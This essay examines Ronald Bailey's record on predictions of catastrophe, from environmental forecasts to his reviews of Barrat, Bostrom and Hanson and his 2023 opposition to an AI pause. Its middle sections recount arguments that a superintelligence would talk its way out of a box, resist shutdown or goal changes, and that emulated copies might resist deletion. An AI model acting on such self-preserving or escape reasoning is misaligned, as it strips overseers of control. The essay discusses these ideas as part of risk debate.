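# Ronald Bailey on Artificial Intelligence and Predictions of Doom

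## Who Ronald Bailey is and why he distrusts predictions of catastrophe

Ronald Bailey is an American journalist who has been the science correspondent of Reason, a libertarian magazine, since 1997. He is best known for arguing that forecasts of environmental disaster have nearly always failed because people overcome shortages through invention. He has also written about artificial intelligence since 2014. At first he took the warnings about it seriously, and later he opposed plans to pause or license it.

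According to Reason's biography of him, Bailey was a staff writer at Forbes from 1987 to 1990 and then produced public television programs, including the weekly series Think Tank and TechnoPolitics. His first book, *Ecoscam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse*, came out in 1993. He then edited three collections on the environment, the last of them *Global Warming and Other Eco-Myths* (2002), and wrote a defense of biotechnology, *Liberation Biology* (2005). In July 2015 he returned to the subject of his first book with *The End of Doom: Environmental Renewal in the Twenty-first Century*.

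Bailey joined the debate about AI in 2014. In that debate, an existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its future potential. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can, and a superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bailey had made his name writing mostly about forecasts of famines, shortages and epidemics, which would be terrible for the people affected but would not drive humanity extinct.

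### The forecasts that failed

Bailey once believed predictions of catastrophe himself. In *Using Our Heads*, Utne Reader's reprint of the introduction to *The End of Doom*, Bailey (2015) names the books that had persuaded him he faced a bleak future: Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a set of computer projections made for the Club of Rome. Two decades later, at Forbes, he noticed that civilization had not collapsed and asked the forecasters why. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, told him that only the timing was off and that the great famines would arrive between 2000 and 2010. Jay Forrester, the MIT professor whose model lay behind *The Limits to Growth*, conceded that the report "overemphasized the material resources side." Bailey became convinced that he was dealing with an ideology more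 than a science.

*The End of Doom* covers famine, resource exhaustion, cancer from synthetic chemicals, mass extinction, genetically modified crops and climate change. Bailey had already made much of the case, including the argument about minerals, in written testimony to a House subcommittee. *The Limits to Growth*, Bailey (2004) told the subcommittee, projected that exponential growth in demand would exhaust known supplies of zinc, gold, tin, copper, oil and natural gas by 1992. Twelve years after that date, the US Geological Survey put known reserves at 33 years of mining at current rates for copper, 25 for zinc and 16 for gold. Those numbers had barely changed in three decades, because mining companies look for new ore when the old runs down, much as a household doesn't buy a lifetime's groceries at once. Known reserves therefore depend on how much exploration has been worthwhile, and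 dividing them by yearly consumption is of little use in predicting when the metal will run out.

The famine predictions were further off. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and in 1970 he sketched a scenario in which four billion people, including 65 million Americans, starved during the 1980s. Food per person instead rose 26 percent between 1970 and the early 2000s, by Bailey's figures, while world population nearly doubled.

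Predictions of extinction are harder to check because nobody knows how many species there are. In *The End of Doom*, a long excerpt from the book in Reason, Bailey assumes there are five million. He takes the biologist E.O. Wilson to be predicting the loss of half of them by mid-century, or about 71,000 a year. A 2014 review in Science by Stuart Pimm and colleagues estimated 100 extinctions a year for every million species, a thousand times the natural rate. That would be 500 a year for five million species, so the two prominent warnings differed by a factor of more than 140.

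Bailey exaggerates a real gap between Wilson's and Pimm's estimates. In the sentence Bailey quotes, Wilson gives the end of the century as the date. Over 85 years, the loss works out to roughly 29,000 species a year, nearly sixty times Pimm's figure. Bailey then compares both estimates with the 709 extinctions since 1500 on the international conservation union's list. That list includes only species that somebody described and later confirmed extinct, so its total is a minimum and can't refute an estimate that is largely about uncatalogued species. Older forecasts are easier to refute. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, said that 75 to 80 percent of animal species would be extinct by 1995, an error too large for any plausible undercount of extinctions to explain.

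Bailey gave the wrong author and date for one of these old predictions. He told Congress in 2004, and repeated in the book's first printing, that Paul and Anne Ehrlich had predicted in 1975 that half the species in most tropical rainforest areas would vanish within about thirty years. He corrected this on publication day in *Venessa Hughes of Buffalo, NY Hates The End of Doom*, a reply to a hostile review in Library Journal, where he said that the botanist Peter Raven had written the prediction in 1994. The date matters more than the name, because it means that in 2004 Bailey was counting as a failure a forecast that still had twenty years to run.

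Bailey's evidence on cancer is stronger. Carson had warned that pesticides were causing a cancer epidemic, yet the age-adjusted incidence of cancer in the United States had fallen by about 0.6 percent a year since 1994. Five-year survival had risen from 50 to 68 percent since the 1970s. The American Cancer Society attributed about 4 percent of cancer deaths to exposure at work and 2 percent to environmental pollutants. But Bailey also reports that childhood cancer rose from 13 to 16 cases per 100,000 over the same decades, for no known reason.

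Bailey thinks the forecasters kept getting it wrong because they were biologists who treated people like a herd of deer, which eats its meadow bare and starves. He says people who run short of something pay more for it, use less of it and look for substitutes. He cites the researcher Vaclav Smil's estimate that a dollar's worth of output in the United States took about 10 ounces of material in 1920 and takes 2.5 now. Birth rates also fall as women live longer, get more schooling and find other opportunities, so more food does not simply lead to more people. Where damage persists, as in overfished seas or dirty air, Bailey blames the lack of an owner, because people who don't have to pay for the harm they cause have no reason to stop.

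He also thinks that predictions of doom sell. His editor told him in 1992 that *Ecoscam* would earn them both some money, but that a book predicting apocalypse would have made him rich. Bailey acknowledges a bias of his own. Research on how cultural values shape beliefs about risk would class him as an individualist, the type inclined to dismiss technological dangers, so he asks readers to be skeptical of his views.

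AI is not among the book's subjects. Neither the introduction nor the magazine excerpt mentions it. The closest that reviewers come is a reference to self-driving cars, which Bailey expects to shrink the world's vehicle fleet, in Sierra Club's *Does "The End of Doom" Have the Solution to Climate Change?*

### Where he changed his mind

Bailey's biggest concession has been on climate change. In *Ecoscam* he relied on satellite readings that showed almost no warming in the 1980s, and the 2002 collection was subtitled *How the Environmental Movement Uses False Science to Scare Us to Death*. Then in 2005 an article in Science traced the missing warming to an error in the satellite record. Bailey wrote in a column that anyone still denying the trend "ought to hang it up." A year later, in a Reason article titled *Confessions of an Alleged ExxonMobil Whore*, he insisted that nobody had paid him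 to take his earlier, mistaken position.

Bailey explained the mistake in an interview for America's Future's *I Want to Believe?* (2008). He said he had probably discounted evidence against what he wanted to be true, and had justified this to himself by recalling that environmentalists had "be[en] so wrong so many times before." His books rely on the same habit of judging a new alarm by the record of those who raised earlier ones. That habit led him to the wrong conclusion on the largest environmental question of his career, and he would apply it to AI in 2023.

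His remedies shifted too. In 2007 he told an audience of Reason's donors that a carbon tax was the least bad way to regulate. By 2015, according to the Niskanen Center's summary of the book's climate chapter, he preferred innovation and an end to fossil fuel subsidies. The excerpt in Reason gives his calculation, which starts from a middle scenario where average world income rises from $10,000 to $60,000 by 2100. Climate damage of 2 percent would cut that to $58,800, and the costliest version of strict emission limits would cut it to $57,000. The 20 percent loss in the British government's Stern Review, the most pessimistic estimate he considers, would still leave average income at $48,000. He concludes from these figures that growth is the better protection. However, his method assumes income will keep growing and subtracts harm from it, so it leaves out any disaster bad enough to stop that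 growth.

### A critic and a reply

Reviewers of Bailey's *The End of Doom* were mostly friendly. Easterbrook (2015), in *Have We Finally Reached Peak Environmental Doom?*, called the research "fastidious and convincing" but thought that Bailey spent too long attacking claims from the 1970s that were already discredited. Roger Pielke Jr., a professor of science policy at the University of Colorado, objected more sharply. Bailey reprinted his objection with a reply in *Malthusians v. Cornucopians, a more critical review of The End of Doom*.

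Pielke agrees that Ehrlich was wrong but disputes Bailey's explanation. Bailey says the Green Revolution, in which the agronomist Norman Borlaug brought high-yield wheat to India and Pakistan, arrived just in time to prevent the famine. Pielke, drawing on the historian Nick Cullather, replies that no such famine was coming and that President Lyndon Johnson had talked up a world food crisis to save a food-aid program that Congress disliked. He adds that the International Food Policy Research Institute found in 2003 that, without the Green Revolution, rich countries would have grown more food and trade would have adjusted. If Pielke is right, Bailey gives the doomsayers too much credit, because his claim that invention prevented the famine assumes that one was coming.

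Bailey answered that the Nobel committee had honored Borlaug for helping to feed a hungry world, that India's wheat harvest jumped 45 percent in 1968, and that "revisionists must revise." The harvest is evidence that the new wheat worked, but none of this shows what would have happened without it. This matters beyond India because a real danger that people averted looks the same afterwards as a false alarm, but it is a reason to heed the next warning rather than doubt it.

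He closed by naming the one big difference between himself and his opponents: "My predictions have consistently proven right and theirs wrong." That overstates his record, and not only on climate. In his 2004 testimony he said world population was likely to top out at around 7.5 billion in 2040. It passed eight billion in 2022, and the book's forecast is a peak of 9.6 billion around 2070. In the same testimony he faulted Ehrlich and Lester Brown, founder of the Worldwatch Institute, for forecasting seven billion people in 2000 when the actual number was six billion. Bailey was right that growth is slowing, but his error was larger than theirs.

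### Precaution, permission and the ozone layer

Bailey's greatest fear about predictions of doom is that they encourage the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be held back until it is shown to be safe. The principle's best-known wording comes from 32 environmental activists who met at the Wingspread center in Wisconsin in 1998. They said that where an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically," and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. The opposite rule is permissionless innovation, under which people may try new technologies without prior approval and society deals with harms as they appear. The Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* allows an exception where someone can make a compelling case that an invention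 will cause serious harm.

Bailey summarizes the precautionary principle as "never do anything for the first time." Drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, he argues that knowledge comes from trial and error, so a rule that forbids error also forbids the trial. Refusing a technology carries risks too, though they are less visible. A ban on nuclear plants removes a feared source of radiation but adds to global warming. Longer drug trials catch side effects, but patients die waiting for the drug. Defenders read the principle more modestly. In *The precautionary principle under fire*, Read and O'Riordan describe the principle as a call for society "to pause and to review before leaping." The Wingspread text supports this reading, since it calls for weighing alternatives rather than for a flat prohibition.

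In June 2015 Bailey applied the argument to *A Dangerous Master*, a book by the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach. Wallach proposed a "Governance Coordinating Committee" for each emerging field, to coordinate its development and oversee its industries. The fields would include robotics and artificial intelligence, as Etopia News noted in *Conflict arises between “permissionless innovation” and “Governance Coordinating Committees”* (2015). In his Reason review, *Riding the Techstorm*, Bailey calls the committees gatekeepers and asks why "fearful status-quo interests" should hold a veto over projects other people would freely choose. The review mentions AI only in passing, as something Wallach fears will take jobs.

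The review's best argument is about ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Wallach had cited the damage from spray-can propellants as an example of technology escaping control. Bailey agrees that nobody could have foreseen the damage, but argues that a committee couldn't have either, so it would have approved the cans. An international treaty banned the chemicals once their effects were known, and Bailey thinks this shows that progress happens through trial and error.

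First, he names the wrong chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons contain no chlorine and do almost nothing to ozone. Manufacturers adopted them to replace chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which did the damage. Bailey correctly blames CFCs in *The End of Doom*, where he recalls having supported a treaty against them in his first book.

The chronology is a bigger problem for him. He is right that CFCs seemed ideally safe when they went on sale around 1930, and that no reviewer of the time would have had grounds to refuse them. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage from theory and laboratory data. They reasoned that CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower air destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss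 from CFCs, but Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and the US government and Sweden moved against most of them in 1978. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica only in 1985, and the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987.

Legislators and regulators had therefore acted against the product in Bailey's example years before anyone found the ozone hole, on a forecast whose cause and effect science had not fully established. That is close to what the Wingspread activists later asked for. The episode supports Bailey against a committee that must approve every invention before its first sale, but it doesn't support waiting for visible damage. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* gives a standard reply to those who cite CFCs in favor of precaution, which is that if the mere possibility of surprise justified a ban, hardly any action would be permissible. That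 reply doesn't fit CFCs, because by 1974 two chemists had described a specific mechanism that other scientists could test.

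## 2014 to 2016: taking the danger of superintelligence seriously

In 2014 Bailey reviewed two books that, like Molina and Rowland's warning, described how a technology could do enormous harm that nobody had yet seen. The two chemists had laboratory data, whereas the machine described in these books did not exist. Bailey still accepted most of what both authors said, though readers of his earlier work might have expected him to group them with Ehrlich.

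### Barrat and the machine that won't stay in its box

The earlier book was *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. Bailey reviewed it in Reason under the title *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, which was online by mid-January 2014. Skynet is the military computer in the Terminator films that tries to exterminate people because it considers them a threat. Barrat thinks something like it is practically inevitable. Bailey calls the book "terrific" and says Barrat makes a strong case that AGI will arrive within a couple of decades.

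An AGI would reach its goals more easily if it were more intelligent, so it would set about improving itself. Computers run much faster than brains, and Bailey relays the claim that the machine would soon be millions of times more intelligent than a person. He also cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argues that any goal-driven system develops drives towards efficiency, creativity, self-preservation and the acquisition of resources, even if nobody programs them in. For example, a machine built to prove theorems has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't prove theorems while it is off, and to gather computers and electricity, because they let it prove more.

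The machine might then kill people because it concluded that they could harm it, or because it had a use for what they are made of, even if it saw no threat. On the second reason, Bailey quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on making such machines safe. Yudkowsky says an AI need neither hate nor love you, since you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

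The obvious precaution is to keep the machine in a "box", with no network connection and with human gatekeepers to guard it. Bailey is convinced by Barrat's argument that this would fail because something millions of times smarter than its guards could talk them into letting it out. Yudkowsky's institute hopes to make the first AGI friendly to humans instead, but Barrat says most AI laboratories are oblivious to the problem, and the Pentagon's research agency is paying for AI weapons. Another proposal is to go in stages, proving each AI safe before using it to help build the next. The AIs might also have components that expire by default, to limit how long a runaway could last. This proposal is the closest to the trial and error Bailey usually recommends, but he doesn't say whether he thinks it would work.

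Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed giving up the research altogether. Barrat rejects the idea as infeasible, and Bailey agrees, because a ban would only move the work out of sight to "rogue regimes and criminal organizations." That is a good reason to expect some research to continue despite a ban, but it doesn't show that a ban would achieve nothing. Hidden research might well go more slowly, and the extra time would help if safety work is behind.

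Bailey ends the review by saying that he had long known of these discussions, that he is "at heart a technological optimist," and that the book had given him much to think about. In Reason's print version, which drops the first person, he writes that Barrat's case would give "even the most cheerful technological optimist" much to think about.

In Quicksilber's *Our Final Invention* (2014), a blogger who read Barrat's book after reading Bailey's review is less easily persuaded, and finds Barrat better on the risk than on the timing. The blogger objects that a computer with a detailed model of a brain wouldn't necessarily think, because modeling a thing is different from reproducing it. The blogger also argues that plotting against humanity seems to require consciousness, which nobody knows how to program, and cites the AI expert Jeff Hawkins's argument that machines won't turn on their makers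 because they lack human desires such as the desire for power.

The doubt about timing is fair, and nothing in Bailey's review answers it. The other objections are weaker. Omohundro's argument applies to any machine that pursues a goal and can work out what would stop it. Such a machine would seek power as a means to its goal, even if it were not conscious and did not want power for its own sake. Hawkins would be right about a machine that doesn't pursue goals over time. The disagreement depends mainly on whether AGI must pursue goals this way, which Bailey doesn't discuss.

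### Bostrom's case, step by step

The second book was *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Reason published Bailey's review, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, online in September 2014 and in print that December. The review starts from an argument the mathematician I.J. Good made in 1965. Technology comes from applying intelligence, so if intelligence can produce technology that improves intelligence, the improved version can do the same again, only better. Bailey writes that this intelligence explosion could take a human-level AI to superintelligence in "days, hours, or even seconds." Bostrom compares the gap between the resulting superintelligence and an average person to the gap between that person and a beetle or a worm.

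Bostrom sees two main paths to such a machine. One is whole brain emulation, in which researchers take a brain apart down to its synapses and rebuild the network in a computer, including its memories and personality. The copy could then start improving itself. The other is to program the AI directly, perhaps as a "seed AI" that understands its own workings well enough to upgrade them. Bailey lists what a superintelligence could do for people, from ending scarcity to ending aging and death. Bostrom thinks it would more likely displace them. It might do so without targeting them, for example by covering the planet with solar panels for its own purposes.

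Developers have only one chance to solve the control problem, and they have to do it before a superintelligence is running, because it would then resist any attempt to change its final goals. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation applies here too, since a machine would expect to achieve less of its current goal if someone gave it a different one.

Bostrom sorts their options into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. The box is a form of capability control. The handlers would ask the confined machine questions, such as how to cure cancer, and use only its answers. Like Barrat, Bostrom expects the machine to get out because "human beings are not secure systems."

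Motivation selection can fail in a different way, with the machine doing exactly what it was told. If developers told it to maximize human pleasure, the best way might be to fill vats with trillions of human dopamine circuits and keep them dosed with bliss-inducing chemicals, with nobody left to enjoy the pleasure. Bostrom therefore suggests giving the machine the indirect goal of achieving what its makers would have wanted after long and careful thought. Bailey calls this a rudimentary version of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition," in which the AI works out what humanity as a whole would really want.

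Bailey concludes that Bostrom is "most likely right" that once a superintelligent AI exists, people will be unable to turn it off or change its goals. He adds that Bostrom "makes a strong case" that working to ensure humanity's survival after "the coming intelligence explosion" is, in Bostrom's words, "the essential task of our age." Bailey's first sentence is conditional on somebody building such an AI, but in the second he treats the intelligence explosion as something that will happen. Reason ran both sentences unchanged in its print edition about three months later.

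Bailey disagreed with Bostrom in two places. Bostrom had dismissed the idea of reaching superintelligence by linking brains to computers, partly because the surgery is risky and partly because the brain would remain the bottleneck. Bailey thought this was too hasty. He suggested that later this century, injected nanobots might connect brains directly to huge amounts of computing power, with the machines doing most of the thinking and the brain supplying the values and goals. This is a reasonable argument that a cyborg could be superintelligent, but a poor one that it would be safe. A slow brain would still have to direct a machine running perhaps a million times faster, and Bostrom's book is about how difficult that is. In the print edition, only a vague remark about technological advances remains of this argument.

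Bailey also disagreed with Bostrom about politics. Bostrom wanted research to go slowly, proposed a worldwide collaboration so that nobody would race ahead, and asked researchers to commit to developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Bailey called this commitment "a nice sentiment" whose universal adoption "seems unlikely," given international and commercial rivalries.

Others in the field thought the premise fanciful. In *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, AI Magazine's reviewer called superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that belonged more to science fiction than to AI, and saw no reason yet to expect harm that could end civilization. Bailey was more willing than the reviewer to take the idea seriously, despite his long experience of failed predictions of doom.

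His acceptance of Bostrom's argument is also hard to reconcile with his general case for trial and error, which assumes that people survive their errors and can correct them. Bostrom argued that they couldn't with superintelligence, and Bailey said Bostrom was most likely right. When Bailey attacked Wallach's oversight committees the following June, he made no exception for superintelligence.

### The 10 percent figure

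To back up the urgency, Bailey wrote that about 10 percent of AI researchers believe the first human-level machine will arrive in the next ten years, 50 percent expect it by mid-century and nearly all expect it by the century's end. He names no source, but the numbers look like a reading of a survey that Bostrom ran for the book with the philosopher Vincent Müller. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Each respondent gave the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

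The review caused some alarm on LessWrong, a forum where people had long debated AI risk. In the thread *[Link] Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* one reader began raising their estimates. Another replied that Bailey had got the survey backwards, since the actual finding was that half of the researchers gave a 10 percent chance by 2022. Bailey's sentence is about how many respondents expected it, not how likely the typical respondent thought it was.

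A third participant checked the graph of individual answers. About one respondent in ten put the chance at 50 percent by around 2020, and about one in ten put it at 90 percent by around 2030. Bailey's figure is about right if "believe" means "think more likely than not," though a commenter thought he had probably reached it by accident. The objector replied, "Gosh, you might be right!" and wished for the raw data.

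His other figures are also roughly right. Half of the respondents put the chance at 50 percent or more by 2040, which is earlier than he said. His "nearly all" is less accurate, since 4 percent said the chance would never reach 50 percent and about 16 percent said it would never reach 90 percent.

Calling these people "AI researchers" without qualification is harder to defend. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and the largest group came from conferences for people already committed to building AGI.

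| Group in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Replies | Median year for 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years after that | Within 30 years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
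| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The columns on superintelligence matter more than the dispute over 10 percent. Bailey told his readers that the jump from human level to superintelligence could take seconds. The median respondent gave that jump a one in ten chance of happening within even two years, and the most-cited authors gave it one in twenty. If they were right, people might have decades to notice and fix problems, and Bailey's usual method suits that situation. Still, the respondents on average put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent.

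Müller and Bostrom also warn that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when anyone asks, and say they meant to measure opinion, not to produce a well-founded forecast. Bailey repeated their dates without these caveats, though he had spent two decades mocking experts whose catastrophe was always a little further off.

### Merging with machines

In the Barrat review, Bailey wrote that the "most hopeful possible outcome" is that people "gently meld" with their machines over the coming decades, becoming nearly immortal and thousands of times more intelligent. He credited the scenario to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who was then a director of engineering at Google. Barrat's objection was that many people will refuse, and that an independent superintelligence will arrive first anyway. Bailey reported this objection without rebutting it.

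The hope comes from his transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and enhance their bodies and minds. He set it out in *Liberation Biology* in 2005. At a debate on the book that August, which Reason printed as *Who's Afraid of Human Enhancement?* (2006), he said all he wanted was to boost people's capacities, restore the natural environment and "make death optional." He dismissed the alleged dangers of biotechnology as "vague, ill-defined, and wholly speculative." Asked for one development he did fear, he named terrorists creating new pathogens, and said the best protection was open research into defenses. His underlying principle was that people should be free to do what they like "so long as they don't harm anyone else," as he told the interviewer Luke Ford, who recorded the remark in *Liberation Biology*. He also told Ford that self-aware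 computers might one day deserve higher moral standing.

Bailey concludes from this that voters should not decide who may enhance themselves. He presented Reason's *Transhumanism and the Limits of Democracy* at an Arizona State University workshop in 2009 and developed the argument two years later in *The Case for Enhancing People* (Bailey 2011), published in The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and ethics. There he argues that nobody has access to absolute truth about how to live, so nobody may use the state to impose a view of it. He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls the idea that a free society should tolerate every reasonable outlook on life. Bailey counts wanting a longer life or a sharper mind as one such outlook, so he thinks the law should protect it "from the will even of a democratic majority." The Amish show that a community can decline a technology without stopping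 others from using it.

In May 2016 Bailey made the case for transhumanism again in the Washington Post. He put it more bluntly in the subtitle of *Ronald Bailey Argues for Transhumanism at the Washington Post*, his own post about the article: "My fellow Americans should not get to vote on what enhancements I might want." The enhancements he meant included information technology as well as biotechnology.

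Critics thought Bailey was failing to consider other people. Reynolds (2009), in *Transhumanist libertarian*, accused him of "a disturbing hostility to democracy." According to Smith (2011), the political philosopher Peter Lawler argued that tolerance would turn into coercion. Bailey partly concedes this in the New Atlantis essay, saying that if enhancements made people much more productive, governments would find it hard to resist imposing them. In the same Washington Post symposium, Charles Rubin objected that individuals modifying themselves or their children would have further-reaching effects than they expected.

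Rubin's objection is strongest when enhancement involves AI. Bailey's case against a majority veto works for a memory pill because the person who declines it is no worse off. But nobody could opt out of living on a planet with an uncontrollable superintelligence. Bailey's own principle about harm to others would therefore permit restrictions on building one, and a right to enhance oneself doesn't imply a right to build whatever one likes. A brain linked to enormous computing power is harder to classify, because it is a private enhancement that might also create a superintelligence everyone has to live with.

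Bailey considers what would happen if enhanced people came to regard the rest as fit for slavery or slaughter. He answers that liberal institutions have increasingly restrained stronger groups from destroying weaker ones, and he sees no reason for this to stop. But those institutions restrained humans who were not vastly more intelligent than the people running them. His argument also depends on enhancement arriving gradually, with "lots of opportunities for course corrections." Neither condition would hold in the intelligence explosion Bostrom describes, in which a machine quickly becomes far more intelligent than any human.

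### Copies that might object to being deleted

Bailey returned to the subject of machine minds in June 2016, when he commented on *The Age of Em* by the economist Robin Hanson at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. An "em" is a whole brain emulation. Hanson supposes that people will scan perhaps a thousand brains, mostly those of highly productive workers, and copy them by the billion. Bailey explains in his Reason review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, that an economy of ems would double in size every month or faster, while the human economy takes about 15 years. Because of competition, most ems would earn just enough to pay for the hardware they run on. Many would be "spurs," copies that an em makes for a few hours' work and that end when the work is done.

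Hanson doesn't expect the spurs to mind being erased. Bailey does, and calls their erasure "a huge potential source of conflict," because each copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. He concedes that a copy with only enough computing time for its chore would have little chance to plan a rebellion. In *Ronald Bailey and Robin Hanson Talk Robot Overlords at Cato*, Bailey writes that this was also his main subject at the event. *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, raised a similar doubt, that ems copied from humans may not want a short life. A reply to the post attributed the spurs' acceptance more to cultural adaptation than to rationality.

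Bailey's doubt closely resembles Omohundro's argument, since in both cases a mind with aims has a reason to avoid deletion. It is also more plausible for an em, which would inherit a human's fear of death and wouldn't have to derive one from its goals.

Superintelligence appears only at the end of Hanson's story. Hanson thinks a direct jump to it is unlikely, but that the em economy could produce it within about two years, after which, Bailey writes, "all bets are off." Bailey mentions that Bostrom thinks a direct jump is possible and extremely dangerous, but this time gives no verdict of his own. He presents Kurzweil's gradual merger, which he calls "creeping cyborgization," as a possible alternative to Hanson's future. Bailey concludes that how one judges the ems depends on whether one sees them "as our posterity or as alien replacements."

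## 2023: against a pause and against a licensing agency

In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4, a language model that outscored 90 percent of test takers on the bar exam. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, which asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Bailey objected on March 30 in a column for Reason's website, *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023), and reworked it for the magazine's July issue as *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). He does not mention in either article that he had found Barrat's and Bostrom's warnings persuasive nine years earlier.

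### The argument against a pause

The July article opens with failed predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, put the odds that the human race would survive to the end of the century at "about three to one against." Ehrlich forecast famines, and Ripley forecast a mass extinction of animals. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell warned that a peak in oil production could bring war, starvation and "possibly even the extinction of homo sapiens." Bailey concludes that people are terrible at predicting the future, especially apocalypses, and that readers should be skeptical of fears about AI.

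He then applies this to the pause letter, whose signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Bailey thinks that would take nearly perfect foresight, which nobody has. He prefers OpenAI's plan to release weaker systems first and learn from what goes wrong, so that nobody has only "one shot to get it right." He regards this as ordinary trial and error.

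Bailey also sees no emergency, because GPT-4 is not a superintelligence. It reasons only when prompted, and the Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in it also wrote that a complete AGI was a long way off. Bailey ends by quoting and agreeing with Robin Hanson, who argued that future AIs may fail in new ways and need new controls, but that it makes little sense to design those controls before anyone knows what the failures look like.

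In the March column, Bailey also listed ordinary predictions that had failed, such as Moon colonies in the 1970s and ten million driverless cars. He doubted that China would join a moratorium, and thought American and European laboratories were more likely to develop AI safely than those under an authoritarian government. The institute answered the point about China a day later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. Bailey dropped the argument about China from the July version.

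### Where he misreads the letter and Yudkowsky

Bailey's quotation from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) leaves out the next sentence, which says that confidence must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects." The institute was therefore asking for more assurance about more dangerous systems, which is less than near-perfect foresight about all of them. A passage Bailey doesn't quote better supports his charge that the letter demanded such foresight. In it, the institute calls for safety protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt," and nobody in 2023 knew how to show that about a large language model.

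His title is also too broad. The institute wrote that it was not proposing a pause on AI development in general, and added in its FAQ that people could keep using systems already on the market. The labs could therefore have spent the six months learning from GPT-4's mistakes, which is the kind of learning Bailey recommends.

Bailey also presents OpenAI as the cautious alternative to the letter, although the institute cited the company in support. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the February 2023 OpenAI essay that Bailey quotes, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it might at some point be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading ones to limit how fast their computing power grows. The institute replied, "That point is now." Altman also favored outside audits before release and thought that slowing down "at critical junctures" would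 probably be important. He and the institute disagreed about when to slow down, but Bailey's article gives the impression that Altman opposed slowing down at all.

Bailey's treatment of Yudkowsky is worse. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, as he explained in an essay for TIME. Bailey quotes him as saying "We need to shut it all down", followed immediately by "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." In that order, "this" appears to mean the shutdown, but in the essay it means building a superhuman AI without being ready for it.

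Bailey also writes that Yudkowsky advises an airstrike on the datacenter of "any entity" that breaks the moratorium. Yudkowsky actually proposed an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a datacenter that a country outside the agreement was building. The proposal is still extreme, and Bailey leaves out its most alarming part, that the allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce it. Yudkowsky added two days later that he meant the risk of retaliation by the other side and did not want anyone to use nuclear weapons first.

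Bailey doesn't answer Yudkowsky's direct objection to trial and error, the method Bailey recommends. Yudkowsky wrote that if people get superhuman AI wrong on the first try, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes ..." Of Bailey's omissions, this one matters most to his own case.

### How much the failed prophecies prove

Bailey's four examples differ in kind. Russell put the odds at three to one against survival, which left a 25 percent chance of surviving, so humanity's survival to 2000 is evidence against his estimate but doesn't refute it. Suppose someone in 1963 thought Russell's figure and a 95 percent chance of survival equally likely to be correct. Reaching 2000 should have lowered their confidence in Russell's figure from 50 percent to about 21 percent.

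Even this may give the evidence too much weight, because no one would be left to record a forecast of human extinction that came true. Anyone alive to check will find that every past forecast of extinction has failed, whether the danger was tiny or enormous. This problem doesn't apply to Ehrlich's and Ripley's forecasts, because many people would have survived the disasters they predicted and written about them, so those forecasts were wrong.

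Campbell's prediction is harder to assess, partly because Bailey gives two dates for the predicted peak in oil production. In March he wrote that production had failed to peak in 2006, but in July he wrote that Campbell had predicted a peak around 2022. Campbell also said only that extinction was possible.

Bailey says the forecasts failed because people adapt to shortages, but that explanation wouldn't obviously apply to a machine that resists correction. His point that forecasters tend to be overconfident and find that doom sells does apply to AI. It justifies giving their warnings less weight, but even a reduced chance of extinction can still be worth a six-month delay. Bailey's list also leaves out the warnings that were right, including the one about CFCs and the ozone layer.

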